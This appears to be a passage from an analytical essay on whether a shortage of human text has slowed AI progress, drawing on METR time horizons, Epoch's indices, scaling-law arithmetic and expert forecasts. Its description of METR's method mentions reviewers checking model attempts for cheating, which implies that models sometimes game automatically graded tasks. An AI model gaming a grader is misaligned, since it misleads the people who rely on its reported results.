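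The index can't measure abilities that its benchmarks don't test, and most benchmarks consist of self-contained problems with known answers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither of the index's top two models met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

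1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task. It averages the times of those who succeed, and estimates the time for some tasks without reliable results.
2. An AI model attempts each task six times. Software marks the results, and reviewers check for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person would need.
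4. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

A curve of this kind has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and k sets how quickly success falls off. With a horizon of two hours and k equal to 1, a model would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Actual results are less smooth than the curve. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

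The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 4 hours and 50 minutes. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

These figures come from different sets of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. That was still too few, and by May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November figure comes from a newer, harder set.

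ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much METR's estimates depend on its measurements of how long people took to complete the tasks. These measurements could be wrong because METR ignored failed human attempts and timed only a few people on some tasks. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

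This matters less for whether progress stopped. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimate, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, long tasks would have looked shorter than they are, and METR would have underestimated the growth.

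### Whether progress slowed

The horizons doubled faster, though they should have doubled more slowly if a shortage of text had held models back. The first three rows below come from Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and the last from Kinniment and colleagues.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
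| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| November 2026 estimate | 110 days | 10-fold |

Greenblatt thought the 2025 acceleration was fairly modest. Companies were spending far more on reinforcement learning, which was a reasonable argument for expecting an eight-hour horizon by that August, but GPT-5 fell well short of it. Several training runs had also been much bigger than GPT-4's, but none had produced a very large jump.

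Forecasts made in advance are a fairer test than trends fitted afterwards. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, while the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and in March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), though she noted that the 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours was close to her original forecast, and neither she nor the old trend had predicted too much growth, although the new tasks make this a rough comparison.

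Epoch's April 2026 study tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results, checked how well each predicted the following months, and repeated this as it added each later result. Progress had clearly sped up since 2023 on three of the measures: the main index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Two straight lines described the progress best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

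Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, did not speed up. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with five chances to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at this sort of work. But WeirdML V2 had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which could be too little to show a change.

Progress continued, and on most of these measures it sped up at about the time the text was supposed to have run out.

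### What drove the gains

The acceleration began around the release of the first reasoning models in late 2024. In the same few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning and devoted more computing power to each answer. Epoch could not separate the effects of these three changes. The changes also depend on one another, because a model gains little from extra computing power per answer unless it has been trained to use it.

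Pretraining contributed too, judging by how much faster OpenAI's models have improved at predicting the company's private code since early 2026. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, most of the earlier progress in pretraining came from better collections of text.

Stanford HAI also sees promise in data quality and post-training, the stages of training after pretraining. Its example is OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model that has 32 billion parameters, nearly 90 times fewer than Grok 4, and matches it on several benchmarks. The same report finds that synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pretraining. Reported model sizes have stayed near a trillion parameters for three years, while training has used increasing computing power. But the leading companies have stopped reporting sizes, so their newest models may be much larger.

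According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind explained in October 2026 why its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the steady trend of the company's internal index. It credited its own increased investment and more computing power. It ruled out a significant contribution from AI speeding up its research, since people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

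Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Either the situation had changed quickly or he was counting help that the October analysis left out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR studied the same effect at Anthropic and concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there.

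None of these accounts attributes the progress to a large new supply of human text. That is only weak evidence that there was no such supply, because a company that had scanned or licensed a valuable collection would have little reason to advertise it.

### Tasks with and without a checker

If developers now depend on reinforcement learning, models should do best where software can grade their attempts. METR's November results mostly fit this. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, which requires judgement, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

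Two months earlier, METR (2026) had called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR's main evidence was a task in which the model has to speed up the training of a small language model. This task is ideal for automatic checking because a program can time each attempt.

Different tasks are hard to compare, since designing a good test may be harder than writing a program. METR avoided this problem in a 2025 study by grading the same work in two ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of 18 real software tasks, but reviewers judged none of it ready to use. Typical faults included missing documentation and poor test coverage. That model is nearly two years old, so the gap between test results and reviewers' judgments has probably changed.

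There is weaker evidence that models *improve* faster on tasks that a program can mark. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields outside software, though the time horizons were very different, and Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also getting better at hard-to-score tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Those tasks came from real work and were not chosen because a program could mark them.

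A checker doesn't guarantee progress either. In OpenAI's figures, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users, even though software can test code. According to the Stanford HAI report from earlier this year, Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with 35 points, up from 28 and a silver the year before. Yet the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. A program can draw a million clocks and check the answers, so a lack of suitable training data can't be a permanent obstacle. Companies may have had little reason to train models to read clocks.

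Models have now solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, which is strong evidence against a ceiling at human level in mathematics. The idea is harder to test for philosophical arguments, where models are still worse than people. That could be because of a ceiling or just because they have not caught up yet. METR's time horizons can't settle the question because they measure how long a task takes a person, not how well the best person could do it.

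METR rejects the idea that its numbers show models improving so fast that they may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, a common suggestion that Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes. METR compares its participants to new hires with no background on a project, while most jobs depend on knowledge of earlier conversations, colleagues and existing systems. Much of that knowledge is unpublished and therefore missing from training sets.

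### How visible a shortage of text would be

Rising scores show that a shortage of text did not stop progress, but progress might have been faster with more text.

The corrected Chinchilla formula suggests that the effect would be hard to see at first. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would use a model of about 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens, slightly more text than Alibaba used for Qwen3. Suppose the developer then gets more computing power but can't find more text, so it uses all the extra power to train a larger model on a single pass through the same 41 trillion tokens.

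| Increase in computing power | Reduction in loss with unlimited text | Reduction with the text fixed | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.0145 | 0.0131 | 90% |
| 100-fold | 0.0241 | 0.0190 | 79% |
| 1,000-fold | 0.0305 | 0.0216 | 71% |

By this estimate, a developer who ran out of text would lose only a tenth of the benefit from the next tenfold increase in computing power. Epoch estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes roughly 20 months. Nobody could detect a loss that small in the capability index, especially while reinforcement learning was raising scores.

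The formula comes from much smaller models, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty for large models may be higher. But the calculation leaves out repetition, rewriting and better training methods, all of which reduce the penalty.

Companies have spent money buying and scanning books, presumably because they thought the extra text had some value. This is some evidence that more text would have helped.

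### What forecasters now expect

Epoch AI's median estimate is that AI training will have used all public human text by 2028, but the organization does not expect this to end progress. In a 2024 study of scaling, it examined four possible limits: electricity, chips, data and delays inside very large clusters of chips. It concluded that companies could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030. Electricity seemed the tightest constraint and data the most uncertain.

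Under the Chinchilla rule, a run that size would use about 800 trillion tokens, twice the effective stock that Epoch projects for 2028. The forecast therefore depends on data other than public human text, such as images, video or synthetic data. Epoch was more confident about synthetic data in its 2025 report on AI in 2030, because reasoning models had by then shown that training on model-written solutions could work.

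The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts wrote for governments, describes three plausible paths for AI progress to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically. A shortage of data or energy could cause a slowdown, and AI systems that help with AI research could cause an acceleration. The experts saw current trends as consistent with further improvement, partly because companies had announced plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

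The most pessimistic wording about data comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. In the November 2026 edition, the panel wrote that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints" (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The panel cited a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of computing power for the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*).

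The panel expects the next advances in AI to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. It calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and thinks the next five could be just as surprising if that pace continues. The panel uses "scaling" to mean adding both computing power and data. One of the replacements it expects for scaling, longer reasoning, also uses more computing power, so it is itself a kind of scaling, though it needs little new human text.

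Epoch AI and the AI100 panel agree that good human text is getting scarce and that developers are finding other ways to improve models. They differ mainly on computing power, which the panel already considers too expensive at the frontier, while Epoch expected it to keep growing until 2030.
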